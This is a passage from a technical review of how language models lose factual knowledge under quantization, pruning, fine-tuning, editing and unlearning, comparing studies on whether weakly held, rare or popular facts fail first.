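# Which Knowledge Breaks First When Language Models Are Fine-Tuned, Quantized, Edited or Unlearned

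## How models hold facts and what each intervention changes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by using the words so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training on a large body of text sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers used in this computation, which store what it has learned about the world. After that, people may round the weights so that the model fits on a cheaper machine, delete some of them, train the model further for a particular job, rewrite an outdated fact, or try to remove a fact that the model should not give out. Any such change is an intervention, and its strength, such as the number of bits removed or training steps taken, is its dose.

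Each of these interventions can also destroy knowledge it was not meant to change, which is called collateral damage. Researchers disagree about which knowledge is lost first, partly because they define "fact" and "loss" differently.

### Facts and tests of recall

Studies usually represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (France, capital, Paris) or (Comoros, capital, Moroni), which appears in print much less often. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) builds its test set, PopQA, from about 14,000 triples covering 16 relations in Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia. A template turns each triple into a question. The test is closed-book, so the model gets no supporting text and has to answer from its weights. Multiple-choice tests are easier, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

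A model can answer a question correctly without having stored the fact. Models often fall back on the most common answer for a relation (such as red for a question about colour), and a person's name can give away their nationality. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for the identifier codes of medical terms. They sampled 50 answers per term instead of taking the most probable one, and counted a term as latent knowledge if any of the 50 was right. When they trained the model on 800 of these codes, it learned the latent ones after an average of 2.9 passes through the data and the others after 11.4. So facts differ in strength even among those a model gets wrong, and presumably also among those it gets right.

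### Why models answer rare facts less often

Most facts appear in few documents, and models do worst on this long tail. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) linked this weakness to the training text by counting, for each question, the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For a question about the capital of the Comoros, these would be documents that mention both the Comoros and Moroni. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55% as the count went from ten to ten thousand.

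Questions with few relevant documents do not seem to be harder in themselves, since people given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the link between document count and accuracy more directly by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the sampled questions that had many documents to remove, which suggests the link is causal. Their document counts are rough, since about 40% of the documents they checked by hand contained nothing useful for the question.

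*When Not to Trust Language Models* uses a measure that is easier to collect, the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 PopQA questions with the least popular subjects, three models ranging from 6 billion parameters to GPT-3 scored 15%, 16% and 19%. Greater size helped mostly with popular subjects.

But frequency does not fully determine which facts a model learns or keeps. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained twelve small models on a copy of Wikipedia in which they had labelled the mentions of each person, place or thing, including indirect ones such as "the team". This let them look up every training step at which a given subject and answer appeared together. The number of joint appearances tracked accuracy better than page views or counts of the subject or answer alone. They then tested their largest model every 20,000 steps and recorded which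 facts it had gained or lost since the last test. It learned about 8% of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together ten times or fewer, and forgot about 5% of those with more than a thousand joint appearances.

The second figure needs care because Gottesman and colleagues appear to calculate these percentages over all the facts in a frequency band, whether or not the model knew them. The model can forget more facts in a band where it knows more, so more forgetting among frequent facts doesn't necessarily mean that a frequent fact, once known, is more likely to be forgotten. The result does show that appearing often doesn't guarantee that a fact is retained. Timing and wording also seem to matter. Among very frequent facts, the ones the model got right had more often appeared with both names spelled out.

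For the largest recent models, the main problem with rare facts is now recall rather than storage. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests the two separately. It calls a fact encoded if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage it came from, cut off just before the answer. It calls the fact known only if the model also answers four plain questions about it, two in each direction (for example, the capital of the Comoros, and the country whose capital is Moroni). Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Letting the model reason before answering raised recall of the rare facts by 20 points and of the popular ones by 11.

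Kandpal and colleagues had extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to be accurate on rare facts. That estimate now looks wrong, at least for facts prominent enough to be in Wikipedia. The newer result also means that when a model stops giving an answer, the intervention may have suppressed the fact without erasing it from the weights.

### What each intervention does to the weights

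Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to a grid. *Qronos* (2025) describes the grid by three numbers: the bit width, which fixes how many values are available (16 for 4 bits, 4 for 2 bits), a scaling factor, which sets the spacing, and a zero point, which sets where zero falls. If grid points lie 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4. Plain rounding works well at 8 bits and badly at 3 or 4. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, therefore compensate as they go: they round the weights of a layer column by column, and after each column they shift the weights still to come so as to cancel the error. They are looking for a rounded matrix $\widehat{W}$ that keeps

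$$\lVert WX - \widehat{W}X \rVert^2$$

small, where $W$ is the original matrix and $X$ holds the layer's inputs on a sample of ordinary text, called calibration text. The method takes a model with 175 billion parameters down to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four hours on a single graphics processor.

Pruning sets weights to zero. The simplest rule deletes the smallest weights, but a small weight can have a large effect if its input is large. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and deletes the lowest products in each row. SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones, much as GPTQ does. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) deleted half the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by 30% under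 Wanda and more than a hundredfold under the simplest rule. Coarser forms of pruning remove whole neurons or whole layers.

Fine-tuning is more training on new examples. At each step the training program computes which small change to every weight would make the new examples more probable, and makes it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss on the new examples and $\eta$ for the step size. Unless the training data includes older material, no term in $L$ protects facts outside the new examples, so the updates can change those facts as a side effect. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used a LoRA of rank 64, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means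 training about half a million numbers instead of nearly 17 million. LoRA limits the possible changes to $W$ but doesn't confine them to particular facts, because the corrected matrix still handles every input.

Locate-and-edit methods try to rewrite one fact and leave the rest alone. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where the model recalls facts. They scrambled the subject's name inside the network to make the right answer less likely, then restored internal states one at a time to see which made that answer likely again. The states that mattered were mostly in the middle layers, in the part of each layer called the MLP, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues concluded that an MLP matrix works like a lookup table that takes in a vector standing for the subject (the key) and returns a vector carrying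 its properties (the value).

Their method, ROME, edits that table. To make a model say that the capital of France is Rome, it computes the key $k_*$ for France, searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce Rome, and changes the matrix to

$$\widehat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a vector chosen so that $\widehat{W}k_* = v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and its inverse steers the change away from directions that other subjects use heavily. MEMIT, a successor, writes many facts at once by spreading the change over several layers, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes it. Both methods have a weak point in the key, which stands for France and not for France's capital. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) reports that edits of this type alter unrelated facts about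 the same subject, and conjectures that this is the reason.

Unlearning aims to remove material. The developer supplies a forget set, which the model should no longer reproduce, and usually a retain set, which it should keep. The bluntest method, gradient ascent, is fine-tuning with the sign reversed: each step changes the weights so that the forget set becomes less probable. Nothing tells it when to stop. A probability can go on shrinking towards zero forever, the loss grows without limit, and a long enough run wrecks the model. Negative preference optimization keeps the same direction and adds a brake. It compares the current probability of each forget-set answer with its probability in the original model; with $r$ for the ratio of the two and $\beta$ for a constant, it multiplies the gradient-ascent step by

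$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}.$$

At the start, $r$ and this factor are both 1, so the two methods are identical. As the answer becomes improbable, the factor falls towards zero, and so do the updates that lower the answer's probability. With either method, developers commonly add ordinary training on the retain set, which protects the knowledge in that set and perhaps closely related knowledge.

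These interventions differ in whether someone specifies which knowledge to change, which matters for collateral damage. Editing and unlearning have a specified target. In fine-tuning, someone chooses what the model should learn but not what it may lose. Quantization and pruning target no particular facts, but their damage is not fully random because the calibration text influences which weights survive. Wang and Bagci therefore compare them with truly random damage, caused by adding random noise to the weights or by deleting weights, neurons or layers at random.

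### Measuring a loss

A known fact is one the model answered correctly before the intervention, and only known facts can be lost. In this report, a flip is a change from a right answer to a wrong one on the same question after the intervention. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) also counts changes from wrong to right as flips.

Counting both losses and gains matters because they can cancel out in the accuracy score. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, then loses 5 of those and gains 5 others after compression, its accuracy is still 60%, but it has lost one in twelve of the facts it knew. Dutta and colleagues compared six quantization schemes with the original 16-bit models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy moved by no more than 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong. Gains and losses roughly balanced, so about half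 of those changes were losses. On TriviaQA, a closed-book test of general knowledge, only 2% to 4% of answers changed this way, so the multiple-choice numbers shouldn't be read as rates of lost facts. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites a separate comparison of models at 8 bits down to 2, in which behaviour also diverged while accuracy looked intact.

Damage can produce as many right answers as it destroys because a model prefers its wrong answers by smaller margins, which makes them easier to change. In the largest Llama 2 model, on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across many subjects), the top option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability when the model was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones. With four options, a changed wrong answer has at least a one-in-three chance of becoming correct.

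For facts, the more useful quantity is the answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and its strongest rival in the undamaged model. If a hypothetical model gives Paris a probability of 0.90 as the capital of France and the best rival 0.01, the margin is $\ln 90$, or about 4.5. If it gives Moroni 0.30 as the capital of Comoros and the best rival 0.20, the margin is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.4. Both answers count as correct in an accuracy score, but if damage narrows each margin by 1, only Moroni falls behind its rival. A fact with a small margin is weakly held. A fact's fragility is how early it is observed to disappear as the dose rises, compared with other facts in the same model.

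There is some evidence that compression affects these gaps much like random noise. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares the share of next-token choices that compression changes with the amount of probability it moves between tokens. The two are nearly equal, and random noise reproduces their ratio to within 4%. The comparison counts all changed choices, whether they were right or wrong, and doesn't identify the facts behind them.

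Popularity can also refer to either the subject, meaning how common the entity in the question is, or the answer, meaning how common the correct answer is. Both are high for the capital of France and low for the capital of the Comoros. They differ when the question is which continent the Comoros belong to, because the subject is obscure but the answer, Africa, is one of the most common. PopQA uses page views to measure subject popularity. Wang and Bagci test the capitals of 78 countries and count how often the country, the capital and the two together appear in an open collection of training text, so they can vary one kind of popularity while holding the other fixed. Two studies that both sort facts into "popular" and "rare" may therefore sort them quite differently.

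### Three positions

One position is that weakly held facts, many of them rare, fail first under any kind of damage. Another is that popular facts lose a larger share of their original accuracy than obscure ones do. The third is that damage first affects facts that are related to what the intervention is meant to change, or that share internal representations with it.

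## The case that weakly held facts go first under any damage

If fragility depends on how firmly a model holds a fact, the same facts should disappear first whether someone rounds the weights, deletes some of them or adds noise to all of them. The type of damage would affect how fast facts disappear, but not their order. The best evidence comes from Wang and Bagci, who damaged eight language models in seven ways and tested them on 16 tasks as the damage increased. Before running each analysis, they preregistered their main predictions and what result would count as a pass.

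### Separating the damage from the task

The eight models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and come from five families (Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi). Four of the seven types of damage are random (noise, zeroed weights, silenced neurons and removed layers), and the other three are the compression methods Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. The tasks include naming capital cities, answering school science questions from the SciQ test, adding two-digit numbers and copying a nonsense word. The study covers more than 1,100 combinations of model, damage and dose.

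Since lucky guesses inflate multiple-choice scores, Wang and Bagci measure how much of its ability above chance a model keeps:

$$c(d) = \frac{a(d)-\kappa}{a(0)-\kappa}.$$

Here $a(d)$ is the accuracy at dose $d$, $a(0)$ is the accuracy of the intact model and $\kappa$ is the accuracy from guessing. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 85% to 55%, the model has kept (55 − 25)/(85 − 25), or half, of its accuracy above guessing.

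They then describe the decline with what they call a rank-one model:

$$c(d) \approx e^{-n\,h(d)}.$$

The term $h(d)$ is the strength of the damage at dose $d$, and it is the same for every task. The exponent $n$ measures how fragile a task is in a given answer format, and it doesn't change with the dose. If one task has $n = 0.5$ and another has $n = 2$, the first keeps 78% of its ability when $h$ reaches 0.5, and the second keeps 37%. When $h$ reaches 1, they keep 61% and 14%. More damage lowers both scores, but the second task always keeps a smaller share of its ability.

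Wang and Bagci first fitted this formula separately for each combination of model and damage. It explained 87% to 95% of the variation under noise, zeroing and neuron removal, 74% to 88% under random layer removal, and 70% to 93% under the compression methods. A good fit means that facts fail in a roughly stable order as the dose of a given damage rises. Whether different damages share an order depends on whether their values of $n$ agree.

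### Agreement between types of damage

Wang and Bagci found that the same tasks tend to be fragile under different types of random damage. After removing the effect of the required answer format, they correlated the tasks' fragility under one type of damage with their fragility under another in the same model. The median correlation over 35 such pairs was 0.90. Fragility was also similar across models under the same type of damage, with median correlations between 0.83 and 0.91.

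Compression was a harder test because Wanda and SparseGPT try to spare the weights that matter most for ordinary text, and this could have changed the order in which tasks failed. Within the same model, tasks' fragility under compression still correlated with their fragility under random damage, with a median correlation of 0.875, above the preregistered threshold of 0.7. A few extreme tasks account for part of this agreement. Without the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one, the correlation was 0.73, still well above chance, since shuffling the task labels gave less than 0.19 in 95% of trials.

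A stricter check uses a single set of exponents for all seven damages in a model. This explained 72% to 82% of the variation, compared with 84% to 91% when each damage had its own set. So the type of damage changes the order somewhat, but much less than it would if each method had its own pattern of losses.

Even so, "any damage" is too strong. All four random damages are spread through the network. As a control, Wang and Bagci also removed a block of consecutive layers near the end, expecting a different order. They had planned to test this in at least five models, but only three kept enough measurable tasks, so the control did not meet their criterion. In those three models, the order under late-layer removal correlated with the order under noise at −0.04, 0.53 and 0.54, while the orders under the random damages correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. The shared order may therefore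 hold only when damage is spread out, and concentrated damage may produce a different one.

### Rare answers among known facts

Wang and Bagci examined which facts go first within a task, because agreement between tasks doesn't show this. They looked only at facts the model knew and calculated each one's survival, the share of damaged versions of the model that still got it right. They counted how often the answer appears in Dolma, an open collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens. For capitals, they counted how often the country and capital appear together.

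Facts with common answers survived longer. The median rank correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for the science questions. The correlation was positive in all eight models and under each of the seven kinds of damage, with medians from 0.23 to 0.41 across the kinds of damage.

Common words might survive just because they are easier to write, whatever the question. A control task tested this by listing twelve keys in the prompt, each with a three-digit code, and asking for one of the codes. The model had to write the code but didn't have to recall it from its weights. Frequency hardly predicted survival on this task (0.08), so the effect seems to depend on recall.

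The result for capitals also held after a counting error was fixed. A shortcut in the search index had returned zero joint appearances for two pairs, Bulgaria with Sofia and Italy with Rome. The corrected counts were about 540,000 and 900,000, and recounting every pair raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.48.

The effect is moderate, however. Averaged over all damage, the model kept 0.17 more of its ability on the quarter of facts with the most common answers than on the quarter with the rarest. The corresponding gap between the tasks with the largest and smallest answer margins was 0.33. The test also covered only national capitals the model already knew, which are better documented than most long-tail facts, so it can't show what happens to facts that appear in only a handful of documents.

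Wang and Bagci also found that damaged models' wrong answers tend to be more common than the correct ones. When a damaged model wrongly named another capital from the test, that capital was more common than the correct one in 62% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In multiple-choice questions, 48% to 62% of wrong choices were the most common of the three wrong options, compared with 33% expected by chance.

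A damaged model that drifts toward common answers will sometimes be right by accident when the correct answer is common, and the fact will appear to have survived. This probably explains little for capitals, because only 2% to 11% of wrong written answers named another capital from the test, and a model that rarely guesses a capital will rarely guess the right one. The problem could be larger for questions with a few obvious default answers, such as which continent a country belongs to. Wang and Bagci's frequency effect is tied to the answer, since the country's popularity had no clear effect once they held the capital's frequency constant.

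### Why a small margin should mean early loss

The usual explanation for a shared order is the answer margin. Let $m$ be a fact's margin in the intact model. Suppose that damage shifts this margin by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, which grows with the dose. The model still answers correctly as long as the shifted margin is above zero. If the shifts follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero, the probability of survival is

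$$P(\text{survival}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$.

If one fact has a margin of 4 and another has a margin of 1, then at a dose where $\sigma = 1$, the first survives with a probability above 0.999 and the second with a probability of 0.84. At a dose where $\sigma = 2$, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.69. The calculation is the same whether the shifts come from rounding, pruning or noise. If each method moves margins about equally in both directions, regardless of the fact, each will tend to remove the weakly held fact first.

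Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested this formula on reward models, which score candidate answers for training other models or choosing among their outputs. The margin here is the difference between two candidates' scores, and a change means that the model prefers the other candidate after 4-bit quantization. Between 89% and 100% of changed decisions had an original margin smaller than $2\sigma$. When Shewale and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ on half of the comparisons and used it to predict changes in the other half, the formula predicted too many changes in all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, typically by 20% to 45%. The Gaussian curve is therefore only an approximation, but the changes did occur mostly at small margins, as expected.

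Small models also made more decisions by margins narrow enough for the damage to reverse them. In the Qwen3 reward models, the share of comparisons with a margin below $2\sigma$ fell from 25% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7% at 8 billion.

Other measurements support the assumption that damage adds a shift to the margin. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) compares margins before and after rounding the weights of a small model that chooses among options. The fitted line has a slope between 0.95 and 1.01, so wide margins did not shrink much faster than narrow ones. But the shifts were not centred on zero. At 3 bits they lowered the margin by more than 1 on average, and the original margin explained only 39% of the variation in the new one. The original margin still predicted fairly well which answers would change. Across the types of compression tested, a changed answer had the smaller original margin in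 72% to 99% of comparisons with an unchanged one.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) finds the same concentration using the model's confidence in its top answer. In one of the two models tested, questions on which the intact model was less than 70% confident made up 16% of the test but accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed decisions, depending on the compressed version. Still, one 4-bit version changed 11 of the 18,125 decisions on which the intact model was at least 90% confident.

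Wang and Bagci apply the argument to whole tasks. They measured each task's average margin in the intact model by comparing the correct answer with the strongest wrong answer supplied with the question. Tasks with smaller margins tended to fail earlier in every model, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.73. The margin predicted fragility better than the intact model's accuracy did in six of seven models, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern.

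They also derive how fragility should depend on the margin. If survival depends only on the ratio of a task's typical margin $\mu$ to the size of the shifts $\sigma(d)$, then $-\log c$ must be a function of that ratio. According to the rank-one model it must also be the product $n\,h(d)$, in which one factor depends only on the task and the other only on the dose. Only a power of the ratio satisfies both conditions, which gives

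$$n \propto \mu^{-\beta}, \qquad h(d) \propto \sigma(d)^{\beta}.$$

The median estimate of $\beta$ across the eight models was 1.95. If $\beta$ were 2, a task with half the typical margin would be four times as fragile. Estimates for single models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07, and Wang and Bagci call this analysis exploratory, so 2 is only a rough guide.

The Gaussian formula and the rank-one model can't both be exactly right. For the two facts in the example, the rank-one model requires the ratio of their $-\log P$ values to stay the same at every dose. Under the Gaussian formula, the ratio is about 5,500 when $\sigma = 1$ and 16 when $\sigma = 2$. Averaging over a task's many questions, which have different margins, may hide the conflict. The margin argument therefore explains the order in which facts are lost more convincingly than the exact rate.

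### Where the margin argument fails

Wide margins offer little protection when damage is severe enough. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) compares several ways of converting the same trained model to 8 bits. When a conversion largely preserved accuracy, the answers that changed were overwhelmingly those with small margins. But some conversions went badly wrong and changed a large share of all answers, including confident ones, and margins then did little to predict which ones would change.

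Shewale and colleagues found a less extreme failure when they moved from reward models to generative judges, which are language models that compare two answers and choose "A" or "B". The formula predicted that 23.6% of one judge's decisions would change, but 37.6% did. Many of the changed decisions had margins of three to five times $\sigma$, where a normal distribution allows almost no changes. The shifts for this judge must have had more extreme values than the formula assumes.

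The most direct counterexample concerns text that a model has memorized word for word. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, pruned 729 of the 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2-XL. These heads pass information between positions in the text, and the ones removed were not needed for predicting Wikipedia text. After pruning, the number of memorized 32-token passages that the model could reproduce fell from 5,540 to 473, even though its predictions of Wikipedia text improved slightly.

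The model held these passages strongly. Before pruning, the gap between the scores of its top two tokens averaged 7.7 on memorized text and 2.0 on other text. Pruning reduced the gap to 3.9 on memorized text and 1.8 on other text, so it shrank wide gaps much more than narrow ones.

Part of the loss may come from the length of the passages. If each of 32 tokens independently had a 98% chance of survival, the whole passage would survive only 52% of the time. Facts with short answers are less exposed to this problem. But length doesn't explain why the average gap fell by half. The heads that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro had selected were unnecessary for ordinary text but seem to have contributed heavily to reciting memorized text. Margins predict losses well only if the damage affects all knowledge equally.

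### From tasks to single facts

The margin argument is about individual answers, and Wang and Bagci's evidence for it is weakest at that level. Among known capitals and science facts, a fact's margin in the intact model correlated with its survival under compression at only 0.09 to 0.13. Answer frequency correlated more strongly with survival, at 0.23 to 0.37.

Some facts are consistently more fragile than others, so random variation can't be the whole explanation. A fact's survival under the four random damages correlated with its survival under compression at 0.58 to 0.71. The margin, as Wang and Bagci measured it, captures little of what makes a fact fragile.

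Part of the problem is probably that their margin compares the correct answer with three wrong answers supplied by the test, while the survival scores come from answers the model wrote freely. A model asked for the capital of the Comoros may easily rank Moroni above three listed cities and still be close to writing something else. When Wang and Bagci scored survival by letting the damaged model choose among the same listed answers, the margin of single items predicted it at 0.55 to 0.66. The other studies in which margins worked well also used a fixed set of options.

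Measuring margins against every possible next token might not solve the problem, though. Wang and Bagci tried this when predicting the fragility of whole tasks. Among tasks answered in the same format, these margins had almost no correlation with fragility (−0.03), compared with 0.80 for the simpler margin over listed answers. Wang and Bagci don't report whether margins against every possible next token predict the loss of single facts.

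Another difficulty is that which items a model loses depends partly on the particular damaged copy. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, studied a related kind of fragility, the tendency to change an answer when the options in a multiple-choice question are reordered. They added the same amount of random noise to two copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, using different random numbers for each. The correlation between the two copies in which questions were fragile was only 0.15.

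The damage in that experiment was severe, since 4-bit rounding of about the same strength cut the model's accuracy from 49% to 35%. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model that 4-bit rounding damaged less, the match between the fragile questions before and after rounding was 0.64. At 8 bits, the match was above 0.9 in both models. Damage may therefore affect items more randomly as a model approaches collapse.

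Wang and Bagci also found weak agreement on single items. Survival under one type of random damage correlated with survival under another at a median of 0.26, just short of their preregistered threshold of 0.30. The correlation between two runs of the same type was barely higher. One damaged copy is therefore weak evidence about any particular fact, and the consistent differences appear only after averaging over many copies.

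This position combines the claim that weakly held facts are lost first with the claim that rare facts are lost first, but the link between the two is not fully established. Wang and Bagci connect them by supposing that models answer questions about rare facts with smaller margins. That is plausible, but frequency still predicted which facts survived when they held the measured margin constant. Either their margin is a poor measure of how firmly a model holds a fact, or frequency also protects facts in some other way.

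### Earlier evidence from classifiers and patients

The idea that compression removes unusual cases first is older than today's language models. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 unpruned image classifiers with sets of 30 pruned to different levels. Removing 70% of the weights lowered average accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 76.7% to 75.0%, but accuracy on 372 of the classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Dutta and colleagues later found a similar contrast in language models.

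Hooker and colleagues also identified the images on which the pruned classifiers' most common prediction differed from that of the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, these were about 10% of the test images. Human raters judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. They judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. Hooker and colleagues concluded that pruning damages performance on the long tail of unusual examples.

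This evidence bears only indirectly on lost facts. Unpruned classifiers were right on only 40% of the affected images, so in many cases pruning can't have removed something the classifier knew. An image can also be difficult without being rare. *As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on two older types of language model that sort texts into categories. Pruning again did the most harm to a difficult minority, in this case longer and more complex texts. But apart from the very largest categories, affected texts appeared in both common and rare categories. This supports the claim about weakly held answers better than the claim about rare ones.

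Pruning seems to hurt rare words more than common ones. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) pruned a language model and trained a small classifier to identify nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from its internal states. The rarer a word was in the language model's training text, the more accuracy fell. But for words that were rare in that text and common in the classifier's training examples, accuracy barely changed until pruning passed 40%. Part of the apparent damage to rare words therefore came from the classifier having seen too few examples of them.

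A similar pattern appears in people with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of words and objects while leaving most other abilities intact until late. Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015), in *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, found that patients did better on familiar items and on typical members of a category. Patients also tend to lose specific knowledge before general knowledge. For example, a patient may still know that a robin is a bird after losing the word "robin".

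Telling similar things apart requires a precise internal representation. Simulations with small neural networks suggest that distortion affects the distinguishing features of unfamiliar things first because networks encode those features less robustly. Wang and Bagci point out that researchers had reproduced the patients' pattern by damaging networks of only 100 to 300 units. They claim that patients and language models lose knowledge in a similar order, but not that brains and language models share a mechanism.

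The parallel is weaker for some kinds of brain damage. Rogers and colleagues also tested people whose understanding of words and pictures had suffered after a stroke in other parts of the brain. Familiarity affected this group less consistently, and earlier studies had sometimes found that such patients understood less common words better. The proposed reason is that these strokes damage the ability to select the relevant knowledge, and common words can require more selection because they have many uses. So in people the order of loss depends partly on where the damage is, as it seemed to when Wang and Bagci removed late layers.

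*The contribution of executive control to semantic cognition* gives two reasons why common concepts last longer in semantic dementia. People have had more opportunities to learn these concepts, and so have language models. Patients also keep encountering them during the illness, which may help preserve them. A model that is compressed once and not trained again has no such continued exposure.

### Limits of the shared order

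GPTQ is the main exception among the compression methods that Wang and Bagci tested. Task fragility agreed across models at 0.92 and 0.93 under Wanda and SparseGPT, but the median agreement under GPTQ was 0.095, and the preregistered prediction failed. This is hard to reconcile with their other results, because GPTQ followed the random-damage order within each model (0.53 to 0.90) and that order was similar across models. GPTQ may also cause changes that differ from model to model. The 0.095 estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only six pairs of models.

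The evidence on frequency comes from two recall tasks with short answers, and the word counts come from an open collection of text that may differ from the models' training data. The shared order didn't extend reliably to tasks with long answers, and it may not hold in much larger models. Within the Qwen family, agreement between random damages fell from 0.96 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.76 at 14 billion, then rose to 0.84 at 32 billion.

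Most importantly, Wang and Bagci did not test fine-tuning, editing or unlearning. These interventions change weights in content-dependent directions, so they may shift some margins far more than others. For example, if an update lowers one fact's margin from 4 to −1 and another's from 1 to 0.5, the model loses the fact it held more strongly and keeps the weaker one.

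## The case that popular facts suffer more

Wang and Bagci found that compression removes facts with rare answers first, but two other studies reach the opposite conclusion. Wu, Semenova and colleagues found in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) that compressed models lose a larger share of their accuracy on popular subjects than on obscure ones. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on false facts and found that facts with popular answers were more likely to flip. The first study sorts facts by subject and the second by answer, so an objection to one result may not apply to the other.

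### Popular subjects under compression

Wu and colleagues applied 11 compression methods to a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to 4, 3 or 2 bits, deleted 30% to 70% of them, or removed up to a quarter of the layers. They also tried N:M pruning, which keeps a fixed number of weights in every small group, such as two of every four consecutive weights.

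Their main test was PopQA. They sorted its questions by the subject's Wikipedia page views and split them into three equal groups: the head (most popular subjects), the middle and the tail. The intact Llama model answered 26% of all the questions correctly. Its accuracy was about 30 points higher on the head than on the other two groups, which works out to roughly 46% versus 16%.

With such different starting points, the number of points lost is a poor guide to which group suffered more. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate a retention rate, which is a group's accuracy after compression divided by its accuracy before:

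$$r_g = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{c,g}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{0,g}}.$$

They then subtract the retention rate for all questions together, $r$, to get what they call the relative retention shift:

$$RS_g = (r_g - r)\times 100.$$

Suppose compression lowers accuracy from 46% to 30% on the head and from 16% to 12% on each of the other groups. The head keeps 65% of its accuracy and the tail keeps 75%. Overall accuracy falls from 26% to 18%, so the model keeps 69% overall. The head therefore has a shift of about −4 points and the tail about +6. The model still answers far more head questions than tail questions correctly, but it has lost a larger share of its correct head answers.

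On PopQA, Wu and colleagues compared 35 compression settings in each of the three models, and the tail kept a larger share of its accuracy than the head in 104 of the 105 cases. The difference was small under mild compression. With GPTQ and two other methods at 4 bits, every group stayed within 5.3 points of the overall retention rate. When half the weights were deleted, the tail was 16.5 to 28.4 points above the overall rate. Under N:M pruning, the tail was 22.7 to 39.5 points above it and the head was 3.6 to 14.4 points below. One method of removing whole layers produced even wider gaps between tail and head, which peaked at 42 to 53 points, depending on the model, when 10% to 15% of the layers were removed.

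The result was less consistent on a second test, Head-to-Tail, which has about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic research and general knowledge. The tail kept a larger share than the head in 82 of the 105 cases. The differences were usually smaller, and the head kept the larger share under several quantization settings.

### Subject popularity and known facts

Wang and Bagci reply that subject popularity is the wrong way to sort facts, and that the comparison should include only facts the model knew before it was modified. They did not reanalyse Wu and colleagues' data, so these possible explanations still need testing.

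The argument about subjects rests on their test of capitals. The capital's frequency correlated with survival at 0.48 to 0.70 when they held the country's frequency constant, while the country's correlated at only −0.22 to 0.18 when they held the capital's constant. If the same pattern holds in PopQA, sorting its questions by the subject's popularity would mix fragile and robust facts in every group.

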